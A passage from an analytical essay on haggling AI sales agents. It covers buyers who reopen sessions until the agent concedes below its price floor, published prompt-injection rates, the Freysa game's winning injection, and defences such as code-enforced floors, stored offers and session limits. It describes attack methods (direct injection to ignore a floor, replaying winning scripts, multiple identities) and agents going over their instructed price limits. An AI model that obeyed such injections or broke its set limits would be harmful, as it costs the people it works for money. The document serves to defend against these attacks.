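| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | practically 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
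| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The published rates are lower in every row, and the gap is widest at 100 and 200 attempts, as one would expect if some cases are much harder than others. Even so, the rates rise sharply from one attempt to many. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 look nearly equal at one attempt, but attackers with 15 attempts succeed almost three times as often against Opus 4.8.

Results also depend on the attacker and the setting. VentureBeat reported that an attacker that adapts to the model succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Those rates are about 14 times and four times the benchmark's 0.5%.

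A clean result doesn't rule out failures, in prompt-injection tests as in bargaining tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of such scenarios. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 rates that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it covers, but more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

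TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures as average success rates per attack. For Sol, the rate is 3.77% when the instructions come through a tool, such as a web page or an email, and about 0.05% when the user gives them directly. A buyer who tells a seller's agent to ignore its price floor is making a direct attack. If 1,000 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a rate of 0.05% would mean a 39% chance of at least one success, but we can't tell from the average alone whether attempts meet those conditions.

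None of these percentages is a concession rate, but developers could publish results for price floors in the same form.

### A test for a negotiating agent

The owner should first decide which prices count as failures. The invented seller has two obvious thresholds, the floor of 900 and the cost of 800. Reporting results at both shows whether the ranking of two agents depends on the threshold. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of autonomous agents, ran this check on its own pass mark of 0.75. The ranking of models by pass^3 changed little when the mark moved to 0.70 or 0.80, but noticeably more at 0.60 or 0.90.

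A random sample of the catalogue gives a fair estimate of the average, and the owner can add scenarios that caused trouble elsewhere, such as buyers whose budget is below the seller's cost. Forty products with 300 sessions each make 12,000 sessions, which would cost about 120 dollars at the earlier estimate of one cent per session, based on the attacks on GPT-4o. If all 12,000 are clean, the rule of three limits each product's concession rate to 1% and the share of the catalogue with a serious weakness to about 7%. With 300 products and 40 sessions each, those limits would be about 7% and 1%. For SABER, the number of scenarios seems to matter only moderately. When Feng and colleagues cut their requests from 159 to 80, the error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 it was 2.9.

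Every session should start fresh, with the same model, instructions, temperature and software as in the live shop. In half the sessions, the simulated buyer should send the same opening and follow fixed rules for his offers, so that differences between deals come from the agent. In the other half, he should vary his opening price, wording and tactics, including threats, invented deadlines and prompt injection. Attackers did much better when they varied their wording than when they repeated it, and only a test with both kinds of session can show whether buyers would too.

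The owner should then take the scripts that won a concession and replay each, say, 100 times. Only the replays should count towards a script's success rate, because he picked the script for having succeeded once. This stage comes closest to what an adaptive buyer does. To save sessions, he can stop replaying a script early if it clearly won't reveal one of the agent's weakest points, as Jones and colleagues suggest for their queries.

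The owner also needs to check whether the sessions are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends comparing the observed pass^k with the average success rate raised to the power k, and looking for a shared cause if the gap is large. The owner can test one product by running ten batches of 100 sessions on different days. If each session had a steady 1% chance of a concession, about four of the ten batches would have none. If eight had none and the other two had five each, something that changed between days, such as the provider's model or the shop's stock data, probably affected the result.

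For each scenario, a useful report would give the number of sessions, the number of concessions and the lowest price, with an upper limit for p where there were no concessions. It would also show average exposure at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sessions, marking figures that go beyond the number of sessions run. It would give the rate for the weakest script and the expected yearly loss for several assumed shares of buyers who resample.

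A tester can use the same scenarios to compare two versions of an agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as consistently solved if every run succeeds, then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose status changed. Suppose 12 products were clean with the old instructions but not with the new ones, and 3 changed the other way. If the change in instructions made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

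A new model version may have different rates, so the owner can't extrapolate from an old test and has to repeat it after each update. Extrapolation also fails if software blocks every sale below the floor on some products, because a fitted beta distribution will miss the resulting ceiling on exposure. Feng and colleagues give a version of their formula in which a fixed share of requests never succeeds, but with 100 sessions per product the owner can hardly distinguish a rate of zero from a very small one.

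The fitted numbers also come from one set of products and one way of bargaining. Buyers with better scripts would face a different distribution of rates, and Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts under that change. Feng and colleagues checked their predictions for up to 20 times as many attempts as they had measured, so an owner with 300 sessions per product has some support for a forecast at 1,000 sessions and very little for one at 100,000.

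## Price limits, consistent offers and undoing a deal

The hypothetical seller loses money to persistent buyers because its price floor of 900 is only a sentence in the model's instructions. The simplest remedy is to have ordinary code check each price after the model proposes it.

### A floor in the software

The check takes four steps.

1. The model writes its reply and puts any price in a separate field with a fixed format.
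2. Ordinary code reads that field and compares the price with the floor.
3. If the price is high enough, the code sends the reply and records the price as the shop's current quote. If not, it blocks the reply, and either has the model write another or sends a prepared refusal.
4. At the checkout, the code completes a sale only at the recorded quote.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* uses the third step on its simulated buyers. When a buyer's model bids more than its budget, the software discards the reply and samples a new one. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the supplier's model has even less to decide, because fixed rules set every price and every acceptance and the model only puts the decision into words. Its instructions tell it to repeat the exact price, and the software refuses any acceptance whose price differs from the current quote by more than 0.005.

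The last step matters because the text of a reply may not match its price field. In a sample conversation from Liu and colleagues, the seller turns down $50 and writes "I'll accept $60 for one", but the action field contains only a rejection, so code that reads the field would find no price. If the text had offered a price below the floor, the checkout would still block the sale, but the buyer would have the offer in writing. A shop can avoid this by having code set the price before the model writes anything.

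For the invented seller, the effect depends on what the agent does after the code blocks a price of 600. It might fall back on the floor of 900, or it might resume bargaining and settle near 940 as usual. The table gives the average best price in each case.

| Sessions | No check | Blocked sessions end at 900 | Blocked sessions end near 940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 936.6 | 939.6 | 940.0 |
| 10 | 893.6 | 922.3 | 924.6 |
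| 100 | 715.3 | 905.5 | 914.9 |
| 1,000 | 600.0 | 900.0 | 907.6 |

With the check, the owner no longer sells below cost, and he makes a profit of about 105 even from a buyer who runs 100 sessions. Buyers also have far less reason to run more sessions. For a buyer who already holds an offer of 915, the average gain from one more session falls from 3.17 to at most 0.17.

A buyer who can run enough sessions still pays close to the floor. The owner should therefore set the floor at a price he would accept from any customer who keeps trying, not at the lowest price he could bear. The same applies to a purchasing agent's price cap, such as the one Xu and Zhu's buyer uses in every session.

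*E-Commerce Bench* gives an example of how much prices can vary above an enforced floor. One supplier would not sell a medicine for less than 101.27 yuan a unit. GPT-5.6 Sol bought a batch at 103.11, less than 2% above that floor. When it came back for more and cited the old price, the new price ended up at 116.74. A buyer able to hold both sessions before committing would have kept the first price.

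The benchmark's agents did not get this close to the floor on average. Accepting a supplier's opening quote gets a buyer halfway from the market price to the floor, and the 18 models got between 60% and 81% of the way. On repeat purchases from the same supplier, 16 of them showed no clear sign of pushing the price down over the year. But they had little chance to resample because each message took 30 minutes of a simulated ten-hour working day. A buyer whose sessions took almost no time or money could probably do better.

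A price floor also covers only the price. An agent can offer free delivery, a second unit or a generous refund without going below the floor, so the code has to value the whole deal, which is hard when the terms are in free text. Even in *E-Commerce Bench*, which otherwise uses a structured format, an agent joins a supplier's paid membership by saying so in its message, and a classifier has to recognise the intention.

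### Training against violations

Training can make an agent less likely to propose a forbidden price. In training, Liu and colleagues ended the session and gave their buyer's agent the lowest possible reward, −1, when it offered more than its budget. Leaving without a deal gave a reward of 0.

They then tested the agent against sellers with different instructions. When the seller begged for a higher price, the share of sessions in which the buyer went over budget fell from 7.81% (standard error 1.19 points) to 0.20% (standard error 0.20 points). Each figure comes from 512 sessions, four for each of 128 products, so 0.20% is one session.

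| Seller's manner | Over budget before training | After training | Exposure over 100 sessions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.35% | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| Begging | 7.81% | 0.20% | 18% |
| Insulting | 18.95% | 0.20% | 18% |
| Refusing nearly every offer | 36.72% | 1.17% | 69% |

The last column assumes that sessions are independent and have the same chance of a violation. Under that assumption, a rate of 0.20% gives an 86% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 sessions. The rates count prices the buyer proposed, not completed deals, but a supplier can accept an offer above the buyer's limit.

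One violation in 512 sessions leaves the true rate very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 1.1%, so the chance of at least one violation in 100 sessions could be between 0.5% and 67%. The violation occurred on one product, and other products may have much lower rates or none.

A supplier who resamples can choose how to negotiate, so the row with the highest rate matters most to the owner. The trained agent went over budget about six times as often with a seller who refused nearly everything as with one who begged.

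Training probably has trouble removing the last violations. Liu and colleagues used 512 sessions in each training step. At a rate of 0.20%, only about one of those sessions contains a violation, so the penalty rarely applies. More capable models may not need this training. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort stayed within its budget in all five of their tests without it. But no test had more than 512 sessions, and finding no violations in 512 sessions is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%.

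The evidence for sellers is similar. The specially trained seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* never went below its cost in either of two tests, which had different numbers of buyers and different budgets. Before training, it did so in 14.8% of episodes in the main test. Other models' rates changed between the two tests. Llama 3.3's rate fell from 35.9% to 16.4%, while that of a Qwen model without extended reasoning rose from 38.3% to 45.3%. A rate that an owner measures with one kind of buyer may therefore be far off for another.

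Training and a check in code work well together. A trained agent rarely triggers the check, so ordinary customers seldom see a blocked or rewritten reply, and the check stops the violations that remain after training. Training alone is not enough if a counterparty can run thousands of sessions.

### One stored offer per buyer

A price floor limits how good the buyer's best session can be, but each new session still gives the buyer another chance at a lower price above the floor. The owner can prevent this by letting only the first session set the price for each buyer and product. When that session ends, the software saves the last price the agent offered. In later sessions with the same buyer, the agent quotes that price and cannot go lower until the offer expires.

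With a stored offer, the average price the invented seller receives is 936.6 whether the buyer runs one session or 100. Adding the floor check raises it to 939.6. Stored offers help most when ordinary prices vary a lot. For the seller whose prices were spread evenly between 900 and 980, a buyer with 100 fresh sessions paid an average of 900.8, while a buyer with a stored offer would pay 940.

The software has to store refusals as well as prices, or a buyer whose first session ended without an offer could start again. Each time an offer expires, the buyer gets a new draw. If the invented seller's offers lasted a month and it had no floor check, a buyer who returned every month would have an exposure of 11.4% over a year. The owner should also limit the quantity, because a reseller who drew a price of 600 could otherwise buy fifty units at that price before the offer expired.

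Storing an offer is a more reliable way to keep it consistent than setting the temperature to zero. At temperature zero, rounding errors can still change a session, and a buyer can get a new answer by rewording his messages, as the best-of-N attackers did. A stored offer does not depend on what the buyer writes in later sessions.

*E-Commerce Bench* computes a supplier's random draws from the supplier, the product and the session number, so the same moves in the same session always get the same responses. A shop could use the buyer's account instead of the session number. Repeating a script would then gain the buyer nothing, although he could still try different offers to see which works best against his fixed draw.

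All of this requires the shop to recognise a returning buyer. One who opens ten accounts gets ten stored offers.

### A firm price

If the owner stores a single offer for everyone, that offer is a posted price, and there is nothing to gain by resampling. Economists also have an older argument for posted prices, unrelated to language models.

Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, considered a seller who meets buyers one at a time. They found that he should quote each buyer a single take-it-or-leave-it price, provided that the buyers are risk-neutral (they care only about their average gain) and he can commit to the price. This holds for one object or many, for a finite or infinite number of buyers, and whether the seller already knows the distribution of what buyers will pay or learns it as he goes. Haggling lets him charge some buyers more than others, but it also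 encourages buyers to refuse high prices, and he loses more from those refusals than he gains.

For example, suppose each unit costs the seller 800, and 60% of buyers value it at 1,000 and 40% at 900. A firm price of 1,000 earns the seller 200 from 60% of buyers, or 120 per buyer on average. A firm price of 900 earns 100 from every buyer.

Now suppose he haggles. He starts high, and if the buyer refuses, he comes down to 900 with probability r. For a buyer who values the product at 1,000, refusing is worth 100r on average, so he will not accept an opening price above 1,000 − 100r. The seller's average profit per buyer is

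0.6 × (200 − 100r) + 0.4 × 100r = 120 − 20r

He gains 40r from buyers he would otherwise lose, but gives up 60r on the others, so his best choice is r = 0, a firm price of 1,000. If the two groups swapped sizes, the average profit would be 80 + 20r, and his best choice would be r = 1, a firm price of 900.

Resampling makes haggling worse for this seller. The high opening price works only if a buyer who refuses it risks the seller not coming down. A buyer who can open another session after each refusal will get 900 eventually, so for him r is practically 1.

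A shop may not meet the theorem's conditions. A buyer who dislikes risk might pay 970 at once to avoid an even chance of losing the deal. In the example, with r at one half, this would raise the seller's average profit to 122, slightly more than the firm price earns. But a buyer who resamples can avoid that risk by easily starting fresh sessions, so the seller can't expect to earn this premium from them.

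The seller also has to be able to commit to a price. A price that comes from a database is a much stronger commitment than one in the model's instructions, and the agent can still answer questions and recommend products.

Other conditions concern the market. A seller with several interested buyers at once can make them compete. Biswas and McHardy find that the choice between a fixed price and an asking price open to discounts depends on the expected cost of haggling, price competition and the seller's attitude to risk. Language models have lowered the cost of haggling for both sides. A shop may also install a haggling chatbot to attract customers who like getting a discount, a benefit that Riley and Zeckhauser's comparison leaves out.

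### Reviewing deals before they are final

An owner who wants to keep haggling can have a person approve unusual deals. If every deal below 910 needed approval, the reviewer would see about 113 deals from 10,000 customers with one session each, 100 of them because the price collapsed to 600. That is a manageable number, and the reviewer can catch mistakes that a price check would miss, such as a promise of free installation.

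The agent has to tell the buyer that the deal depends on approval. Otherwise, rejecting the deal at review means cancelling it, and the buyer may already have a contract or a claim for compensation.

### When a shop can cancel

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned wrong information from a chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Staff later told him that the airline did not accept such applications.

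According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*, Moffatt claimed $880, and the tribunal rejected what it described as, in effect, the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* reports that the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded $650.88, roughly the difference between the two fares.

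According to the law firm Lerners, the chatbot's answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out retroactive applications, but Moffatt had not read it. The tribunal did not hold this against him because, as Business Law Today puts it, a consumer need not check one part of a website against another. By the same reasoning, if an agent sells below the minimum price stated in a shop's terms, those terms may not protect the owner.

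Better contract terms might have helped the airline. The tribunal rejected its contract defence because it had not produced the relevant terms, according to a passage quoted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024), a discussion on a mailing list for lawyers. One contributor doubted that such terms would survive scrutiny against a consumer, and another called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere.

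Moffatt believed the chatbot, but a buyer who has seen 99 offers near 940 and then takes one at 600 has good reason to think something went wrong. In common-law countries, a contract is generally void if one side made a mistake about a term such as the price and the other side knew it. Singapore's Court of Appeal applied this rule in Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com (2005), where a website had listed S$3,854 laser printers at S$66. The court refused to enforce the buyers' large orders because the buyers knew the price was an error.

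Deciding what a buyer knew is harder when software made the deal. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), the same court considered trades on a cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software had failed, and the exchange reversed the trades the next day. The majority held that the reversal broke its contract. Both sides had traded through programs that always respond in the same way to the same input, so the judges looked at what the winning side's programmer had known. He had not expected his program to trade with people acting under a mistake. One judge dissented and would have let the exchange undo the trades.

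A buyer who writes a program to reopen negotiations until the price falls below the seller's likely cost is in a weaker position than that programmer, because the buyer is looking for mistakes. The seller would still have to prove that intent. A price of 600 on a list price of 1,000 could pass for a clearance price, and the buyer can say he thought he had bargained well. The 99 earlier sessions would be the seller's best evidence, but only if the seller can show that the same buyer ran them.

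The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 2024 as a template for national laws, addresses this problem more directly. Under its article on unexpected actions, a party cannot rely on an action by the other side's automated system if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it.

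The resampling buyer probably meets the second condition, since he has seen what the agent normally charges. A careful owner may have trouble meeting the first. If his tests showed that the agent sells at 600 once in 100 sessions, he will struggle to argue that he could not have expected such a sale.

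## Limiting how many sessions one counterparty gets

A stored offer protects the owner only if the shop recognises a returning buyer. Online sellers faced this problem long before language models, in name-your-own-price selling, where a buyer bids for a flight or a hotel room and the seller accepts if the bid reaches a hidden threshold. A buyer who can bid as often as he likes can start low and raise his bid in small steps until the seller accepts, so some sellers restricted repeat bids.

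### Repeat bids against a hidden price

Priceline, the best-known of these sellers, allowed one bid per itinerary. A customer whose bid failed could try again only after changing something, such as the hotel's quality rating. The University of Florida's *Researcher* (2004), a press release on a study of this rule, describes how buyers got round it without breaking Priceline's user agreement. A traveller who wanted a five-star hotel near Disney World would first bid low for one. If that failed, he bid more and added another part of Orlando where he knew there was no five-star hotel. Priceline's system treated this as a new itinerary, but only the hotels near Disney World could match it. Air travellers did the same with neighbouring airports, and a website explained the methods and published winning bids.

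*Partial-Repeat-Bidding in the Name-Your-Own-Price Channel* (Fay, 2004) compares the one-bid rule with unlimited bidding in a mathematical model. Both give the seller the same expected profit, but profit is lower when only some buyers can evade the limit.

In the press release's example, Priceline would set a threshold of $60 under the one-bid rule and hope that some customers bid more. If everyone could rebid, it would set about $80. Suppose customers who bid once pay $80 on average at the lower threshold, and those who rebid pay exactly $60. If three customers in ten rebid, the average price falls to $74. Raising the threshold to $80 would recover that money from the rebidders, but the seller would lose every one-time bidder who offered between $60 and $80.

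Fay also found that profit does not consistently rise or fall as the number of repeat bidders grows. A seller who can't stop evasion may therefore gain by encouraging everyone to rebid, depending on how many already do. By the same reasoning, if most of a shop's customers haggle through software, the owner may do better with unlimited sessions and a higher enforced floor than with a limit that only the least sophisticated customers obey.

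While a threshold on Priceline stays the same, a buyer learns from a failed bid that any lower bid would fail too, and the best price he can get is the threshold itself. *Implications of Expected Changes in the Seller's Price in Name-Your-Own-Price Auctions* examines thresholds that change without the buyer's knowledge, where his best sequence of bids may not rise at every step. The invented seller's language-model agent is an extreme case because its answer can change in every session, so a buyer may succeed by repeating a failed offer.

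### What an attempt costs a person

Some German sellers allowed unlimited bids, so a buyer could find the lowest price the seller would accept by raising his bid in tiny steps. Most people find that tedious, and the size of their steps indicates how much they would pay to avoid making another offer. Hann and Terwiesch (2003), in *Measuring the Frictional Costs of Online Transactions*, used the sellers' records to estimate this cost. The median ranged from €3.54 per offer for a portable music player to €6.08 for a handheld computer. Buyers who had used this kind of shop before had lower costs.

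*Measuring individual frictional costs and willingness-to-pay via name-your-own-price mechanisms* (Spann, Skiera and Schäfers, 2004) estimated each buyer's cost of placing a bid and the most they would pay. *Measuring Frictional Costs in E-Commerce* (Hinz and Spann, 2010) reports those estimates for 68 people who bid on flights from Germany to Majorca. The cost per bid averaged 6.23 Deutschmarks (about €3.20) and ranged from nothing to 36 marks. On average, buyers would pay up to 353 marks for the flight. The average cost per bid across all customers was probably higher, because the method needed at least four bids from each person and so left out everyone who gave up sooner.

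The model also shows how the cost of an attempt changes what a buyer offers. Suppose he will pay at most W, believes the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between L and some price above W, and can bid twice at a cost of c each time. His best bids are

first bid = (2L + W + 2c) / 3

second bid = (L + 2W + c) / 3

With the average estimates (L = 178, W = 353, c = 6.23), he should offer about 240 marks and then 297, or 266 if he has only one bid. A higher cost raises both bids because he has more reason to finish quickly. Similarly, Xu and Zhu's buyer typically raises his price cap when each session costs more.

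For the Majorca flights, the average cost of a bid was nearly 2% of what the flight was worth to the buyer. At that rate, a buyer who values the invented seller's product at 1,000 would pay about 18 per session, and he would accept almost any ordinary offer. But the flight sellers also made buyers wait about 15 minutes for each answer. A hundred attempts would take 25 hours, which is too long for most people but only a day's delay for a program.

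People who would pay more also tended to find bidding more of a burden. Terwiesch, Savin and Hann (2005), in *Online Haggling at a Name-Your-Own-Price Retailer*, modelled how a seller can profit from this by giving lower prices to customers willing to haggle and charging the others more. The seller can also design its website to make haggling easier or harder. Software that haggles for everyone would remove much of the difference in burden between customers, and a tedious web form would do little to slow the software down.

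People respond less sensibly to attempt costs than these models assume. In the experiments reported in *Consumer Preference Inconsistencies in Costly Price Offers* (Zeithammer, Stich and colleagues, 2022), participants could pay a non-refundable cost to make one offer for an imaginary product. The computer accepted an offer of b cents with a probability of b in 100. Someone who valued the product at 80 cents and cared only about the average gain should offer 40 cents, for an average gain of 16 cents before the cost, and should make no offer if the cost is higher than that. Participants made offers more often than standard models predicted from the amounts they offered. An on-screen calculator did not fix the inconsistency, but it lowered the sellers' profit. A small fee might therefore deter human hagglers less than the stopping rule suggests, while a buyer's program can follow the rule exactly.

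### One buyer, many identities

A buyer can get around a per-customer limit by posing as several customers. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a 2002 paper by John Douceur. He argued that if nobody vouches for participants' identities, a system can't prevent such attacks except under unrealistic assumptions about how much computing power each participant has.

Makoto Yokoo and colleagues showed in 2004 that false identities can also break an auction that is otherwise hard to manipulate. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value the other bidders receive. Honest bidding is the best strategy as long as each person has one identity. Suppose one bidder values a pair of items at 100 and a rival values it at 60. If both bid honestly, the first bidder wins and pays 60. If the rival instead enters under two names and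 bids 101 for a different item under each, both names win. Without one of the names, the other would still outbid the first bidder and win its item. Neither name therefore reduces what the others receive, so the rival pays nothing for both items.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated false identities in a market where language models traded used cars. Twelve selling identities dealt with twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest seller controlled three, six or nine of those identities and described poor cars as good ones. Buyers rated their purchases, and when an identity's rating fell below 0.3, the seller retired it and opened a new one with a rating of 0.8.

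With three false identities, the dishonest seller took less than 5% of sales revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model. Those nine identities made up three-quarters of the sellers, so the buyers avoided most of the bad cars, but they also traded less, making about six bids per round instead of ten. The false identities' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers stayed close to the maximum, but the buyers did not use this difference consistently. In the test with six false identities, instructing buyers to compare each seller's price, description and rating cut the dishonest seller's revenue share by about 30%.

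This result concerns fraud by sellers and rests on only three runs per setting, so it doesn't measure how well a resampling buyer would do. It does show why the starting position of a new identity matters, because in this market a new name had a better rating than the one it replaced. A shop that gives every new account three negotiations creates the same incentive to start over under a new name. It could instead quote new customers a fixed price and let them haggle after their first purchase, though it would then lose the newcomers that a haggling chatbot might attract.

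### What a shop can count

Each way of recognising a buyer puts a different price on a second identity.

| What the shop counts | What a second identity takes | What honest customers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | A private window | Nothing |
| Email account | Another free address | A few minutes to register |
| Phone number or payment card | Another number or card | Personal details before they have bought anything |
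| Delivery address | A friend or a collection point | People in one household share a limit |
| Official identity document | Another person's help | A good deal of privacy |
| Signature of a shopping agent | Another agent | All users of one agent may share a limit |

To limit sessions per buyer, a shop has to ask who the buyer is before the negotiation starts. Most shops learn a customer's card and address at checkout, but a buyer who runs 100 sessions and keeps one deal checks out only once. If the other 99 sessions were anonymous, the shop can't use his card to link them to him.

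When programs do the shopping, a shop also needs to know whom each program represents. Payment companies began to address this in 2025. That October, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an approved shopping agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key and the shop can check the signature. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, took up a similar scheme for web robots in general. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, has the customer sign a record of what the agent may buy.

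A signature from the agent's provider doesn't identify the customer. If 50,000 people use the same shopping assistant, the shop can't limit them to three sessions in total. It needs a customer number that stays the same across sessions, or a promise by the provider to limit each user's attempts. Visa's scheme lets an agent pass on details that help the shop recognise its customer, but a customer who wants to resample has a reason to choose an agent that withholds those details.

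A shop can also limit attempts without learning who the customer is. A trusted company checks each person once and gives them, say, three digital tokens a month for negotiations. The shop accepts one token per session and can verify that it is genuine, but neither the shop nor the company can connect it to the person. Privacy Pass, a standard from 2024, uses tokens that work roughly this way. The drawback is that the shop can't tell which sessions belong to the same buyer, so it can't store one offer per buyer and repeat it in later sessions.

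Limiting sessions per counterparty is easier for an owner whose agent buys from suppliers. Suppliers are usually companies with registration numbers and bank accounts, and they expect a customer to check both. If the agent negotiates only with registered suppliers, each extra identity costs a supplier as much as setting up a new company.

### Charging for attempts

Suppose the invented seller allows three sessions per identity and a new identity costs the buyer 10, perhaps for another phone number, which comes to 3.33 a session. A buyer who already holds an offer of 915 expects to gain only 3.17 from one more session, so he stops.

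After their first three sessions, about 87% of resampling buyers would still have a best price above about 922, and for them three more sessions are worth more than 10 on average. A buyer who follows the stopping rule would use about seven identities on average and spend 64 on the extra ones. About 22% of these buyers would still get the price of 600. The owner would receive an average of 848 per unit from buyers who follow the rule, which is above his cost of 800 but well below the 936.60 he gets from customers who negotiate once. Without any limit, buyers with nearly free sessions would all pay 600.

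An enforced floor makes the same limit much more effective. If blocked sessions end near 940, as they usually do, three more sessions are worth only about 8.90 to a buyer who holds an offer of 940. About nine in ten resampling buyers would then stop after their three free sessions.

The owner could also charge for sessions and keep the fee, whereas the 64 that the buyer spends on phone numbers goes to phone companies. Three steps give the smallest fee that protects the owner.

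1. A buyer who holds out for a concession needs 1/p sessions on average.
2. He therefore pays fees of fee/p in total.
3. These fees cover the owner's loss on the unit if the fee is at least p times that loss.

For the invented seller, this gives a fee of 1% of 200, or 2 per session. At a fee of 1, the owner receives 700 from each resampling buyer, including fees, and loses 100. At a fee of 5, the buyer settles for an ordinary discount, and the owner receives about 934. But the calculation requires knowing p. If some script wins a concession in 10% of sessions, the fee has to be 20.

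Few shoppers would pay 5 to talk to a chatbot. The owner could deduct one fee from the price if the customer buys. A customer who negotiates once and accepts would then pay nothing extra, but one who leaves without buying would lose 5, so many people would probably not start. *Beyond Posted Prices* (Spann, Zeithammer and colleagues, 2017), a review of research on prices that buyers help to set, mentions a 2011 study that found an entry fee profitable in name-your-own-price selling when combined with an adaptive threshold that buyers can see. A visible threshold gives customers a better idea of what they are paying for.

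Delays between sessions can also limit resampling. If an account can open only one session a day, a hundred sessions take more than three months. But a buyer with ten accounts needs only ten days, so a delay works only if accounts are hard to get.

The owner could instead cap the total number of sessions for each product, but then resampling buyers would crowd out honest ones. In the earlier example with 10,000 customers, the hundred who resample open 6,340 of the 16,240 sessions, or 39%. The owner can see this extra traffic without identifying anyone, so he could switch a product to a fixed price whenever its number of sessions per sale rises sharply.

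In a November 2024 game, players paid for each message they sent to Freysa, a language-model agent that controlled a sum of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to give it away. Most of each fee went into the prize. According to reports at the time, 195 players sent 482 messages, the fee rose from about $10 to about $450, and the winner took about $47,000. If those numbers are right, the fee grew by about 0.8% per message and players paid about $56,000 in total.

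Fees did not protect the money. By the end a message cost about 1% of the prize, so it was worth paying for anyone who thought they had a better than 1% chance of winning. The prize also grew with every failed message, whereas a shop doesn't lower its price because earlier buyers failed to get a deal. Players could read each other's messages and learn from them. The winning message persuaded the model that its function for sending money was meant for receiving it, a mistake that a check in ordinary code would have blocked.

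### Whether resampling is legitimate

Honest shoppers also open more than one session, for example by asking about a sofa on Monday and returning on Friday after measuring the living room. A limit that refuses a fourth session would annoy such people and would also block flatmates who share an address. If the shop repeats its last offer when a customer returns, he loses nothing. A customer who has used up his sessions could still buy at the posted price.

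Comparing offers is also a normal part of buying. Economists since Stigler have treated it as sensible behaviour, and few people object when someone phones a shop twice and gets a better price from the second assistant. The agent's randomness strengthens the buyer's case. If it quotes 925 to one customer and 955 to the next for no reason related to either, the second can fairly say that by trying again he is only seeking the price the first one got. The University of Florida's release makes a related point about Priceline, that customers have an equal chance of paying the same price for the same room if everyone can rebid.

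Customers who negotiate once may pay for the bargains of those with better software, though. In the yearly example, resampling by 1% of customers adds 12,500 to the owner's loss. To recover that from all 10,000 customers, he would have to charge each of them 1.25 more, or 6.24 more if 5% resample.

The strongest objection concerns deception. A buyer who opens thirty accounts to get round a stated limit misleads the shop about how many sessions he has had, while one who returns under his own name hides nothing and lets the shop decide how to treat him. Priceline's rebidders fell in between, since they disguised their bids but kept within the user agreement. An owner who wants to rely on a limit should therefore state it before the negotiation begins and say what happens to deals that break it.
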